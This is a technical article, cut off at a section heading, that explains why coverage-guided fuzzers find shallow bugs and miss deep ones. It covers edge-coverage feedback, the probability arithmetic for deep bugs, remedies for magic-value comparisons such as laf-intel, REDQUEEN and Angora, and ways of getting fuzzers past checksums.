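# Why fuzzers find shallow bugs and miss deep ones, and which AI failures hide the same way

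## What does a fuzzer do, and what makes a bug deep?

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on a very large number of generated inputs and recording those that make it fail. Software companies use fuzzers mainly to find security holes. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, has helped developers fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities and 28,000 other bugs in 850 projects, according to Herrera's *State Space Search in Fuzzing* (2024). But a fuzzer often finds many bugs in its first hours and then almost none, although bugs remain. Fuzzing researchers call the remaining bugs deep. People who audit AI models by putting them in many situations face a similar difficulty when a model misbehaves only under rare conditions. How similar the two problems are depends on what makes a bug deep, which depends on how a fuzzer works.

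The word "fuzz" comes from a 1988 course assignment at the University of Wisconsin. A researcher there was working from home over a phone line one stormy night, and noise on the line kept crashing the programs he was using. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989, published in a journal in 1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So deliberately fed streams of random characters to 88 utility programs on seven versions of UNIX. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung. A program passed if it ended normally, even if its output was wrong. In 2013 Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which added a lightweight record of the code each input ran and used it to decide which inputs to build on.

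Fuzzers differ in how much information they use about a program's internals. A black-box fuzzer, such as Miller's, uses only the program's inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer, such as AFL, adds lightweight code to the program to record which parts run. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic, usually by turning branch conditions into formulas and solving them, which takes much more computation per input.

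### The coverage-guided loop

Most grey-box fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they keep any input that makes the program run code it has not run before, and mutate it further. Someone first has to connect the fuzzer to the program. A library does not run by itself, so *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski's manual for the fuzzer of that name, tells users to find or write a small program that reads data from a file and passes it to the library. This connecting code, called the harness, determines which parts of the software can run. The user also supplies valid sample files, called seeds, which make up the first corpus, the store of inputs that the fuzzer mutates. The fuzzer then repeats five steps, hundreds or thousands of times a second.

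1. It picks an input from the corpus. AFL prefers a small set of short, fast inputs that between them cover every edge so far (an edge is a jump from one block of code to another), and it skips most of the rest.
2. It mutates the input: it flips bits, adds or subtracts small integers, overwrites a field with a value such as 0 or the largest integer, or splices two inputs together.
3. It runs the program on the result, through the harness, while the measuring code records the edges that execution crosses.
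4. If the mutated input crossed an edge that no earlier input had crossed, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus, where it becomes material for later rounds. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.
5. If the program crashed or ran past its time limit, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to investigate.

The last step is harder than it looks because a program can write outside its own memory and keep running. Users therefore often compile in a sanitizer, which is extra checking code that stops the program at the faulty access.

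Steps 3 and 4 rely on a record of edge coverage. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which republishes the original AFL design notes, describes how it works. At compile time, AFL gives every block of code a random number. At each jump, the measuring code combines the numbers of the block the program left and the block it entered to get a position in a 64-kilobyte table, then adds one to the cell there. Two runs that go through blocks A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks but cross different edges, so edge coverage distinguishes them, while a list of visited blocks would not. AFL also sorts the count for each edge into coarse ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, and so on up to 128 or more) and treats a move into a new range as new behaviour, so it registers a change when a loop runs twice instead of once, but not when it runs 48 times instead of 47.

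This coarseness is deliberate. The number of complete routes through a program grows exponentially with its branches and loops, so a fuzzer that kept one input for every route would have too many to handle. The drawback is that AFL discards an input if it has already seen all of the input's edges, even when the input crosses them in a new order.

### Depth as a probability

Take a fuzzer without feedback, whose runs are independent of each other, and let $p$ be the chance that one run triggers a given bug. One run misses the bug with chance $1-p$, and $n$ runs all miss it with chance $(1-p)^n$. So the chance of finding it within $n$ runs is

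$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 0.95 gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. For small $p$, this is very nearly $3/p$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$.

At 1,000 runs a second, a bug with $p = 1/1{,}000$ takes about 3,000 runs, or three seconds, to find, while a bug with $p = 1/1{,}000{,}000{,}000$ takes three billion runs, or 35 days. Herrera reports that the most common campaign length in published evaluations is 24 hours, which would find the second bug about 8 per cent of the time.

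If a bug's trigger needs three conditions at once, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, then a run has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering the bug, because the chances multiply. From here on, "deep bug" means a bug whose trigger needs several unlikely conditions together, so that a generated input has a very small chance of meeting them all. Herrera defines deep bugs as those that depend on a complex set of control and data dependencies, which describes the same thing in terms of the program's structure.

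The number of jumps leading to a location in a program is a poor measure of how likely that location is to run, which depends on the product of the jumps' probabilities. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) gives the example of a small program in which one location lies behind a single jump of probability 0.1, while another lies behind three jumps of probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The second location is more jumps away but about three times as likely to run, because its probabilities multiply to roughly 0.3. Error-handling code is the usual case of this mismatch, since it is often only one jump away but rarely runs.

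More computers speed up fuzzing by a fixed factor, but each extra condition for triggering a bug multiplies the time needed to find it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes OSS-Fuzz as generating some 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. Split evenly, that is at most 200 billion a day for each project, enough to find the one-in-a-billion bug in about 20 minutes. If the bug also required a condition with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the wait would be 15 days, and a second such condition would make it 41 years.

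The chance $p$ depends on both the bug and the fuzzing set-up, so the same bug can be shallow with one set of seeds and deep with another. If the harness never calls the faulty function, $p$ is zero and no number of runs will find the bug. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point when it notes that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in unreachable code.

The formula also limits what we can conclude from a campaign that finds no failures. A week at 1,000 runs a second comes to 605 million runs. If none of them fails, we can be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below about one in 200 million for that way of generating inputs. Even a year without a failure would not prove the bug absent, as Böhme stresses. A tiny $p$ also offers little protection against an attacker who reads the source code and works out the right input, because he is not drawing inputs at random.

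### Reached and triggered

A fuzzer reaches a bug when it runs the faulty code, whether or not anything goes wrong. It triggers the bug when the failure occurs. The program below, shortened from an example in Herrera, shows how different reaching and triggering a bug can be.

```c
static char buf[128];

void foo(int a, size_t b) { memset(buf, a, b); }       /* faulty: b unchecked */
void bar(int a, size_t b) { foo('A', sizeof(buf)); }   /* always passes 128 */

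struct { unsigned char code; void (*handler)(int, size_t); }
    handlers[] = { {0x66, foo}, {0x61, bar} };

void process(const unsigned char *rec) {               /* three input bytes */
    for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
        if (rec[0] == handlers[j].code)
            handlers[j].handler(rec[1], rec[2]);
}
```

The function `foo` writes `b` bytes into a buffer that holds 128, without checking `b`. A record whose first byte is 0x61 goes through `bar`, which always calls `foo` with a length of 128. This reaches the faulty line but doesn't trigger the bug, because the write exactly fills the buffer. A record whose first byte is 0x66 calls `foo` directly with its third byte as the length, so the buffer overflows whenever that byte is above 128. Among random three-byte records, one in 128 reaches the faulty line and about one in 516 triggers the bug.

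Both chances are large, and any fuzzer would find this bug quickly. But if coverage is measured by which functions have run, the harmless 0x61 record covers `foo` and `bar`, while the 0x66 record covers only `foo` and so adds no coverage. Fuzzer users routinely shrink a corpus by deleting inputs that add no coverage. Herrera points out that this would delete the 0x66 record, the only one of the two from which a small mutation leads to the overflow. He adapted the example from an analysis of a real overflow that went unnoticed for almost ten years in a well-covered Mozilla library.

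People call a bug "deep" in at least three different situations. In one, the buggy code is hard to reach. For example, Herrera's full version of the program does nothing unless the file starts with a three-byte signature, which random bytes match about once in 17 million tries.

A bug can also be deep because the code runs every time but fails only for a rare value. For example, `100 / (x - 7919)` runs on the first input, but if `x` is a 32-bit integer, it divides by zero for only one of about 4.3 billion possible values.

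A failure may also require a long sequence of events. For example, a server might fail to free a slot whenever a client disconnects halfway through logging in, and crash at the 65,536th such disconnection. Every message and value is ordinary, but a harness that restarts the server for every short input can never trigger the crash.

All of these make $p$ small, but coverage feedback treats them differently. An input that gets past the signature crosses new edges, so the fuzzer keeps it and never has to find the signature again. The division offers no partial success to keep, because every value of `x` except the one that fails crosses the same edges. The server's leak gives almost as little feedback. AFL would register more repetitions of familiar edges, but it stops treating higher counts as new once they reach 128.

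### Why feedback changes the odds

The formula above assumes that every run has the same chance of success. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that this holds for black-box fuzzers that do not adapt to what the program does, but not for fuzzers that use feedback, whose chance of discovering a vulnerability is supposed to grow during the campaign. A coverage-guided fuzzer derives new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its runs are not independent.

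Feedback can enormously reduce the number of runs needed to find a bug. Without it, the bug with three conditions, each of which a mutation satisfies once in a thousand tries, takes a billion runs on average, because all three must hold in the same run. At 1,000 runs a second, that is eleven and a half days. If each satisfied condition opens a new edge, a fuzzer with feedback keeps the first input that satisfies one condition, mutates it until the second also holds, and then does the same for the third. That takes about 3,000 runs on average, about 1,000 for each condition in turn, or three seconds in total. Real campaigns take longer because the fuzzer also mutates other inputs in the corpus, and because a mutation can break a condition that already held.

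AFL++ includes a small experiment on the effect, with GNU patch, which applies lists of changes, called diffs, to files, as the target. The only seed was a dummy text file, and the unguided fuzzer ran for about as many cycles as the guided ones.

| Guidance | Edges reached | Best file generated |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed alone) | 163 | – |
| Blind mutation | 265 | First four bytes of a context diff |
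| Blocks visited | 1,130 | Almost valid RCS diff |
| Edges crossed | 2,070 | Context diff with one chunk |
| Edges and their counts | 2,597 | Context diff with four chunks |

Blind mutation produced only the first four bytes of the diff format. Guided by edges and hit counts, the same kind of mutation built a working four-part diff from a file that contained no diff. A second test used simpler mutations and started from a valid diff. The gap was narrower there, with blind mutation reaching 1,409 edges and the full AFL method 2,040, because the starting file already supplied some of the structure. The only crash in that test came from the full AFL method. These results come from the tool's own design notes and cover one target program, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

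When a fuzzer uses feedback, its chance of finding a bug changes during the campaign, so a bound computed from earlier bug-free runs is out of date. Böhme borrowed estimators from ecology, where biologists use the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many remain unseen. He tested them on AFL campaigns against six programs, 8.2 months of computing in total, and found the bias reasonably low. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) treated the rising chance of finding a given error as the key problem and introduced new estimators to correct for it.

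The drop from eleven days to three seconds assumes that each condition an input satisfies shows up in the coverage record. If a program tests all three conditions in one indivisible comparison, an input that satisfies two of them crosses the same edges as an input that satisfies none. The fuzzer discards the partial match, so the wait is a billion runs again.

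## Why can a fuzzer not guess a magic value, and what gets it past one?

Programs make an indivisible comparison whenever they check a magic value, a constant that the input must match exactly before the program goes on. A PNG image, for example, begins with a fixed signature, and a PNG reader rejects files that lack it. Fioraldi (2020), in *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants*, reduces the problem to a few lines much like these:

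```c
void foo(uint32_t x) {          /* x comes from the input */
    if (x == 0xBABDCAFE)
        bug();
}
```

The processor compares all four bytes of the magic value in one instruction, so guessing three of them correctly adds no more coverage than guessing none. Four bytes can hold $2^{32}$ values, so a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

If each correct byte led the program to a new edge, the fuzzer could find the four bytes one at a time, in about 256 random tries each, or $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ in all. The table gives average waits at 1,000 runs a second.

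| Width of the value | Blind guessing | Each correct byte rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 65,536 runs, about a minute | 512 runs, half a second |
| 4 bytes | 4.3 billion runs, 50 days | 1,024 runs, one second |
| 8 bytes | 18 billion billion runs, 585 million years | 2,048 runs, two seconds |

Adding computers does not make it practical to guess an eight-byte value. At 200 billion runs a day, the upper limit worked out above for one OSS-Fuzz project, blind guessing would still take about 250,000 years.

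The arithmetic is correct only if every mutation changes the right bytes. If the value is somewhere in a 1,000-byte file and the fuzzer overwrites one randomly chosen byte per run, the rewarded search takes about 1,000 times as long. That is 17 minutes for four bytes and 34 minutes for eight, which is still practical.

A user who knows the constant can supply it in a seed file or in a dictionary, which is a list of byte strings that the fuzzer inserts at random places. The remedies below are for constants that nobody has supplied.

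### Splitting the comparison

In July 2016 an AFL user described a failed attempt to build such a dictionary automatically. He had tried to extract important constants from programs and found the results noisy and not very effective. His message to the AFL mailing list, *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass*, proposed rewarding partial matches instead, by having the compiler break each wide comparison into single bytes. The test above would become:

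```c
if ((x >> 24) == 0xBA)
    if (((x >> 16) & 0xFF) == 0xBD)
        if (((x >> 8) & 0xFF) == 0xCA)
            if ((x & 0xFF) == 0xFE)
                bug();
```

The program behaves as before, but each correct byte now crosses a new edge, so ordinary edge coverage can guide the fuzzer to the full value. Three weeks later a developer known as laf-intel announced a working version in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). This version also splits `switch` statements and calls to the standard functions that compare strings and blocks of memory. Signed numbers need an extra step because their top bit holds the sign. According to *laf-intel instrumentation*, the documentation for the AFL++ version, the compiler turns a signed comparison into a sign test followed by an unsigned comparison, which it can then split.

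Konstantin Serebryany, the developer of the fuzzer libFuzzer, replied to laf-intel's announcement with a variant that does not split the comparison. At each comparison, libFuzzer counts the bits in which the two operands differ, and it treats a new count at that comparison as new coverage. A random 32-bit value differs from 0xBABDCAFE in about 16 bits. If the fuzzer always continues from its best input and flips one random bit of the value per run, it needs about 108 flips on average to correct all 16.

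Serebryany's example was woff2, a library for compressed web fonts, which he fuzzed without any seed files. In the log he posted, plain libFuzzer had covered 24 places in the code and stored two inputs after two million runs. With the bit counts, it had covered 173 places and stored 579 inputs after 1.1 million runs. It also ran more slowly, at about 5,400 runs a second instead of 190,000, probably in part because its inputs ran more of the program.

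Zalewski tried comparison tracing in AFL on two image readers and found no such gain. Tracing slowed the fuzzer by about 15 per cent, and the two versions performed equally well for the first several hours. The traced version did slightly better in some tests, such as when he started from a file that was not an image. This may be because a valid image already contains most of the magic values, leaving the fuzzer few to find. Both men called their own benchmarks crappy, and neither result is strong evidence alone.

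Splitting has drawbacks even where it works. According to the July 2016 proposal, it would slow the program and make the coverage table more crowded. Fioraldi adds that feedback about partial matches can make a fuzzer store so many inputs that it never gets through them all.

The compiler must also recognise the comparison and have the source code. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) found that laf-intel did poorly on `ar`, a program that handles archive files. `ar` checks its magic value with `strncmp`, a string comparison that stops after a set number of characters, and laf-intel split only the versions without that limit. AFL++'s *README.laf-intel.md* lists `strncmp` among the functions its version now handles. Steelix, another fuzzer, doesn't need source code because it tracks the progress of comparisons in the compiled program as it runs. This is slow, and Steelix's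 developers reported that laf-intel managed more than seven times as many runs per second.

### Copying the expected value

Splitting makes a fuzzer search for a value that the program already holds in memory. Aschermann and colleagues built REDQUEEN, a fuzzer that instead reads the value from memory and copies it into the input. It relies on what they call input-to-state correspondence, meaning that programs often compare input bytes after changing them little or not at all. If the fuzzer observes a comparison between A and B, and A appears in the input, replacing that A with B may satisfy the comparison.

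The paper's worked example is a program that compares the first eight bytes of its input with "MAGICHDR". The fuzzer starts from the input "TestSeedInput" and proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the program once and records both operands of every comparison. Here they are "deeStesT" and "RDHCIGAM", because the processor stores the lowest byte of a number first and the strings come out reversed.
2. It adds variants of the expected value that are one higher and one lower, since it does not know whether the program tests for equality or for "less than".
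3. It undoes common encodings. Reversing the bytes turns the pair into "TestSeed" and "MAGICHDR".
4. It finds "TestSeed" in the input and replaces it, which gives "MAGICHDRInput".
5. It runs the result and keeps it if it reaches new code.

For 0xBABDCAFE, the fuzzer would replace the four bytes that the program read with FE, CA, BD, BA. This takes a handful of runs, compared with 2,048 for the rewarded search.

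Step 4 goes wrong when the observed value occurs in many places. The smallest valid ext4 file system image is 64 kilobytes and mostly zeros, so a comparison between zero and some constant yields more than 60,000 possible positions. REDQUEEN handles this with colorization, which overwrites a range of the input with random bytes and checks whether the program still covers the same edges. If it does, the fuzzer keeps the random bytes; otherwise it restores the range and tries each half separately, for up to 1,000 runs in all. Most of the input then consists of distinctive bytes, so an operand that comes from the input usually matches in only one place.

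Recording operands can slow a run by a factor of 50 or more, but REDQUEEN records them only once for each input it adds to the corpus. The millions of ordinary mutations that follow run at full speed. On `readelf`, a program that displays the contents of executable files, copying found 76 inputs with new coverage per minute spent on it, compared with about 9 or 10 for AFL's usual mutations.

The clearest evidence that copying solves magic values comes from an experiment on a small PNG library. Aschermann and colleagues removed the library's checksum tests and compared REDQUEEN with kAFL, the fuzzer REDQUEEN is built on, in 15 one-hour runs each. A hand-written dictionary of PNG's magic values greatly increased kAFL's coverage. REDQUEEN reached the same coverage slightly later, without a dictionary.

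It also found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs in LAVA-M, a set of programs with planted bugs. On the largest program, the next best fuzzer found about two-thirds of the bugs. Aschermann and colleagues took their competitors' numbers from other papers, which used different machines, and they note that planted bugs do not represent real ones. In their own tests on eight real programs, REDQUEEN had the highest median coverage on every program, but its lead over laf-intel on one program and over another AFL variant on a second could be due to chance.

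Copying the expected value into the input fails when the program transforms the input before comparing it. Aschermann and colleagues ran into this with compressed data inside PNG files, base64-encoded text, and strings that a program looks up in a table and replaces with a number. In each case, the value being compared does not appear in the input, so the fuzzer cannot find and replace it. They could have added base64 to the encodings the fuzzer tries, but they expected decompression and table look-ups to be hard for constraint solvers too.

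AFL++ adopted the method under the name CmpLog, and its results vary widely between programs. In *Improving AFL++ CmpLog*, Wiebing, Rooijakkers and Tesink (2022) compared fuzzers on FuzzBench, Google's benchmarking service. On libpcap, a library that reads captured network traffic, AFL scored 98 for coverage and AFL++ scored 4,331. They attribute the gap to magic values, since libFuzzer, which has a comparable method, also did well with 3,461. On Bloaty, a tool that measures what takes up space in executable files, AFL did better, scoring 8,278 to AFL++'s 6,466.

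Wiebing and colleagues traced the second result to repetitive data. CmpLog tries each recorded operand at every position in the input where it matches, byte by byte. An operand with varied bytes led to 28 extra runs, but one that began with eight zeros led to 42,421. Bloaty also disassembles machine code, which involves hundreds of comparisons per input. The fifteen slowest inputs took an average of 53 minutes each, against two minutes in a configuration without CmpLog. The default AFL++ did not complete one pass through its corpus in 24 hours. Colorization did not prevent this, so how much time copying saves depends on how distinctive the compared values are.

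### Following the distance to the value

Angora, a fuzzer from 2018, handles some comparisons where copying the expected value into the input fails. Suppose a program tests whether $3x + 7$ equals a constant. Setting $x$ to the constant does not help, because the program multiplies it by three and adds seven before comparing. Angora can instead measure how far $3x + 7$ is from the constant and look for changes to $x$ that reduce the distance.

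Angora first uses taint tracking to find which input bytes affect the comparison. It labels the input bytes and follows the labels through the program's calculations. It then changes each relevant byte slightly, measures the effect on the distance between the two compared values, and moves in the direction that reduces that distance fastest. This method is called gradient descent. In the test for 0xBABDCAFE, raising the top byte by one changes the distance by about 16.8 million, while raising the bottom byte by one changes it by one, so Angora can tell which byte to adjust first.

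Taint tracking takes a lot of computation, so Angora uses it only occasionally. Angora still needs the source code and a special compiler, as Aschermann and colleagues point out, and it cannot pass checksums. Gradient descent also requires small changes to the input to change the compared value in a fairly regular way. If changing one bit scrambles the value completely, the distance doesn't show which way to change the input.

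### Which remedy works on which comparison?

Benchmarks built from real programs say little about this, since a fuzzer that gains coverage may have passed any of hundreds of comparisons. Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler, in *TEPHRA* (2025), therefore generated small programs that contain nothing except one obstacle. They define an obstacle relative to a set $I$ of starting inputs, as a conjunction of conditions

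$$O(I) = p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_n$$

where every $p_j$ is false for every input in $I$. A fuzzer solves the obstacle when it produces one input that makes all the conditions true, and satisfying some of them does not count. The same line of code can therefore be an obstacle for one corpus and not for another. A valid PNG seed removes the PNG signature as an obstacle before fuzzing starts.

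Sarafov and colleagues generated 26 kinds of obstacle and tried 31 tools on them, mostly fuzzers and variants of fuzzers. Two of the tools served as baselines, a generator of purely random data and KLEE, which treats comparisons as formulas and solves them. Each tool made 60 attempts at each obstacle, with up to an hour per attempt. The whole study used 37.4 years of processor time. Most of the obstacles were chains of nested comparisons, in which a program compares one value after another with constants. The researchers lengthened a chain until a tool had failed at five successive lengths.

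They also made conditions as favourable as they could. Each program used every byte of its input, exited immediately if a comparison failed, and opened a new edge only when the fuzzer had made progress. The table gives the chain length they credit to some of the tools.

| Tool | 16-bit unsigned | 16-bit signed | 32-bit unsigned | 32-bit signed | 32-bit floating-point | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
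| Random data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AFL | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AFL++ with laf-intel | 0 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| AFL++ with CmpLog | 0 | 6 | 64 | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| libFuzzer, rebuilt on LibAFL | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| WingFuzz (based on libFuzzer) | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 | 0 | 64 |
| Angora | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0 | 0 |

Plain AFL did no better on these chains than random data, as expected from the odds of guessing blindly. AFL++ with CmpLog passed 64 unsigned 32-bit comparisons but only three signed ones, although a signed constant is just as easy to copy. With signed 64-bit values it again passed 64. Copying itself doesn't explain this pattern, so the cause is more likely in the implementation. Sarafov and colleagues suggest that mutating signed numbers byte by byte wastes many tries because of how computers represent negative numbers.

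Fuzzers can do worse on narrow values than on wide ones, even though there are fewer narrow values to try. The LibAFL version of libFuzzer passed 1,024 signed 32-bit comparisons but only three signed 16-bit ones. AFL++ with CmpLog passed no unsigned 16-bit comparisons, while random data passed one. Sarafov and colleagues infer that developers have tuned their methods for 32 and 64 bits and neglected other widths.

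On floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions, AFL++ with CmpLog passed six or seven nested comparisons. AFL++ with laf-intel passed one, and every other tool, including KLEE, passed none. Sarafov and colleagues found a bug that made the laf-intel version produce invalid results. The same bug may have lowered its other scores, so they are weak evidence against splitting as a method.

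A second kind of test required a floating-point number inside a narrow interval. Sarafov and colleagues write that no fuzzer beat random data on this test, which matches their figures for 32-bit numbers. In their figures for 64-bit numbers, however, AFL++ with CmpLog hit an interval of $10^{-15}$, while random data hit one of only $10^{-4}$. Such comparisons also stop fuzzers in real software. In ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, two nested comparisons of fractions block every fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz uses.

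No tool was best at everything. Angora led on whole numbers by a wide margin but failed completely on chains of string comparisons. SymCC, which solves comparisons as formulas while running the program, matched blocks of memory up to 16 kilobytes long, compared with 128 bytes for KLEE, the second best. However, SymCC passed only nine or ten nested whole-number comparisons. WingFuzz was seldom first but did well on everything except floating-point chains. Sarafov and colleagues conclude that a combination, such as Angora for whole numbers and WingFuzz for strings, should work better than any single fuzzer.

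The other experiment mixed several kinds of comparison in one program, as real software does. A fuzzer must pass every comparison in a chain, so the kind it handles worst can stop it. The LibAFL version of libFuzzer passed 1,024 comparisons on signed 32-bit values alone, but only four when the chain mixed signed values of different widths. AFL++ without CmpLog passed 64 unsigned 32-bit comparisons, but only six in a chain of all whole-number types, where it often got stuck at a 16-bit comparison. Angora, which handles every width well, still passed 2,048.

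The broad contrasts between kinds of value are safer to rely on than any single score in the table. AFL++ with CmpLog scored zero when all the values were unsigned 16-bit, but passed 16 comparisons in a chain of mixed unsigned values. Some fuzzers also failed at short chains but solved longer ones. EcoFuzz, an AFL variant, almost never passed chains of three to six signed 16-bit comparisons but passed seven in all 60 attempts. Sarafov and colleagues think some fuzzers may favour certain ranges of numbers, so a score would depend partly on which constants the generator chose.

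The larger limit is that the programs are synthetic and contain a single obstacle each. A real program has thousands of other branches to explore, and most mutations miss the bytes that matter, so the scores are upper bounds. A fuzzer that fails under these conditions could still succeed in practice, because a real campaign may run for much longer than an hour or start from a seed that already contains the right value. Sarafov and colleagues go too far when they say it will certainly fail. The scores also don't measure how often magic values block real campaigns.

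The mixed experiment also included programs that computed a CRC, a common kind of checksum, of the input and compared it with an expected value. No fuzzer did better than random data, which passed the check only when the data was two bytes long. KLEE solved it for up to 128 bytes. Rewarding partial matches helps little here, because changing one byte of the data to improve the match changes the whole checksum.

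## Why do checksums stop a fuzzer, and when can they be removed?

A PNG image consists of chunks. Each chunk has a length, a four-letter type, some data, and a CRC-32, which is a four-byte checksum of the type and data. In a 1×1-pixel RGB image, the header chunk ends with the checksum 90 77 53 DE. If a fuzzer changes the width from 1 to 2, the correct checksum becomes 7B 40 E8 DD, but the file still contains the old one. A program that enforces the checksum recomputes it, finds a mismatch and rejects the file before using the new width.

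A CRC-32 checksum detects any change to the data confined to four neighbouring bytes, so mutations that small always fail the check. Larger random changes pass about once in 4.3 billion tries.

*TaintScope* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a bug that a checksum hides. An image reader multiplies width by height by four to decide how much memory to reserve. If both are 32,768, the product is $2^{32}$, which a 32-bit number stores as zero, so the program reserves no space and then writes the whole image into memory. Only the eight bytes that hold the width and height affect this calculation, and any change to them breaks the checksum.

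Weaker checksums are less of an obstacle. Intel HEX, a text format for machine code, has a one-byte checksum on each line, which a random guess matches about once in 256 tries. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates checksums with a function that adds seven numbers and tests whether the sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. About one in eight random inputs passes this test.

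Splitting the comparison into single bytes helps much less with a CRC-32 than with a constant. The fuzzer could find the right checksum for the new width one byte at a time, but the next change to the data would require a different checksum and a new search. A valid seed file makes this worse because it already covers the edge for every matching byte. A damaged file with two correct checksum bytes therefore usually adds no coverage, and the fuzzer discards it.

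In *WEIZZ*, Fioraldi, D'Elia and Coppa (2020) call splitting comparisons ineffective against checksums. That is a little too strong, because Wang and colleagues mention an earlier tool, Corpus Distillation, that rewarded single matching bits and produced PNG files with correct CRCs, but it had to mutate every bit of the file until it reached the checksum field. Checksums remain a problem for ordinary mutation, and *Orion* (2025), which describes a system for automating fuzzing work, still lists them among the conditions fuzzers struggle to satisfy.

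### Compiling the check out

A tester who has the source code can build a separate version of the program without the check. skills.sh's *Overcoming Fuzzing Obstacles* (2026), a short practical guide, recommends conditional compilation, which leaves the production version unchanged. In C it might look like this:

```c
#ifndef FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION
    if (stored_crc != computed_crc)
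        return ERROR;
#endif
```

The fuzzing build defines the macro, so the compiler leaves out the checksum test. The guide recommends doing the same for code that depends on the system time or random numbers, because such code can make the program behave differently from run to run on the same input.

A file that crashes the fuzzing build usually still has a wrong checksum, so the production build rejects it. To confirm the bug, the tester computes the correct checksum, writes it into the file and runs the production build on it.

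### Recomputing the checksum after each mutation

The tester can instead leave the program alone and correct the files. AFL++ and libFuzzer both let users supply their own mutation code, which can repair an input before the program runs. For PNG, this code would compute each chunk's CRC and overwrite the stored one. The fuzzer then tests the unmodified program, so nobody has to repair the crashing files later.

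Repairing checksums requires knowing where each one is, which bytes it covers and in what order to correct them. In a PNG file, for example, each chunk has a CRC, and the compressed image data also contains an Adler-32 checksum of the uncompressed data. The repair code has to correct the Adler-32 first, because the CRC covers it. It also has to handle mutations to a chunk's length, which make it look for the next chunk in the wrong place. If it corrects every file, the fuzzer never tests how the program handles a bad checksum, so it is worth leaving some uncorrected.

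### Finding the check automatically

Wang and colleagues built TaintScope for testers who have only the compiled program and no description of the file format.

1. It runs the program on a valid file with taint tracking and notes every conditional jump that depends on more than 16 input bytes, because a checksum test depends on all the data it protects.
2. It runs the program on several valid files and slightly more than ten damaged ones. If a jump always goes one way for the valid files and the other way for the damaged ones, it is probably the checksum test.
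3. It forces that jump to go the way it goes for valid files, and fuzzes the altered program. It mutates mainly the bytes that affect sensitive operations such as memory allocation, and sets them to extreme values.
4. When a file crashes the altered program, it repairs the file's checksum.
5. It runs the repaired file on the original program and reports a potential vulnerability if that crashes too.

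The repair in step 4 avoids having to reason about the checksum algorithm. The original program accepts a file if

$$\text{Checksum}(D) = T(C),$$

where $D$ is the protected data, $C$ is the stored checksum field and $T$ is any conversion the program applies to that field. (The tar archive format, for example, stores its checksums as octal text.) If both $D$ and $C$ were unknown, a constraint solver could not handle an algorithm as complex as MD5. But TaintScope keeps the data that caused the crash, so the left side is a fixed number that the program has already computed. The solver only has to find a $C$ that converts to that number.

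TaintScope correctly located the checksum tests in all eight programs that Wang and colleagues tried. When Adobe Acrobat read a PNG file, step 1 produced 5,805 candidate jumps, because a byte of decompressed data can depend on all of the compressed data. Step 2 reduced them to one, the real check. Repairing one file took between four and a half and ten minutes, so TaintScope repairs only files that cause a crash.

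TaintScope found 27 previously unknown vulnerabilities, but only 12 involved bypassing a checksum. One of the 12 was in wxWidgets, a toolkit for graphical interfaces. When a PNG file's width was large enough to make the program run out of memory, the program freed the same memory twice. A CRC checksum protects the width, so Wang and colleagues believe random mutation could not have found this bug. But they don't report running the same fuzzer without the bypass, so we can't tell from the 12 bugs how much the bypass improved the search.

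Fioraldi and colleagues' fuzzer, WEIZZ, repairs checksums without taint tracking or a solver. It flips the input's bits one at a time and records changes in the values the program compares. In one example, an eight-byte file ends with the checksum 0C36. After WEIZZ flips a bit in the first byte, the program computes 0CB6 but still reads 0C36 from the file. When one side of a comparison is copied from the file and the other depends on different bytes, as here, WEIZZ treats the comparison as a likely checksum test and disables it, provided the stored value is at least two bytes long.

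To repair the file, WEIZZ writes the computed value, 0CB6, into the checksum field. It then restores the test and runs the program again. If the program takes the same path as before, the repair has worked. Otherwise, WEIZZ rules out the comparison as a checksum test. REDQUEEN, the fuzzer that copies expected values into the input, repairs checksums in much the same way.

In 24-hour runs, WEIZZ covered significantly more code than the fuzzers AFL, AFL++ and Eclipser on five of eight programs. Three of those five read formats with checksums that only WEIZZ could repair, although Eclipser seemed to be catching up on one of the three. WEIZZ also mutates whole fields and chunks, and none of the comparisons isolates checksum repair, so it is uncertain how much the repair contributed. Flipping every bit is slow for large files, and in these experiments WEIZZ did it only for files of up to about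 3,000 bytes.

### Crashes that cannot happen in the real program

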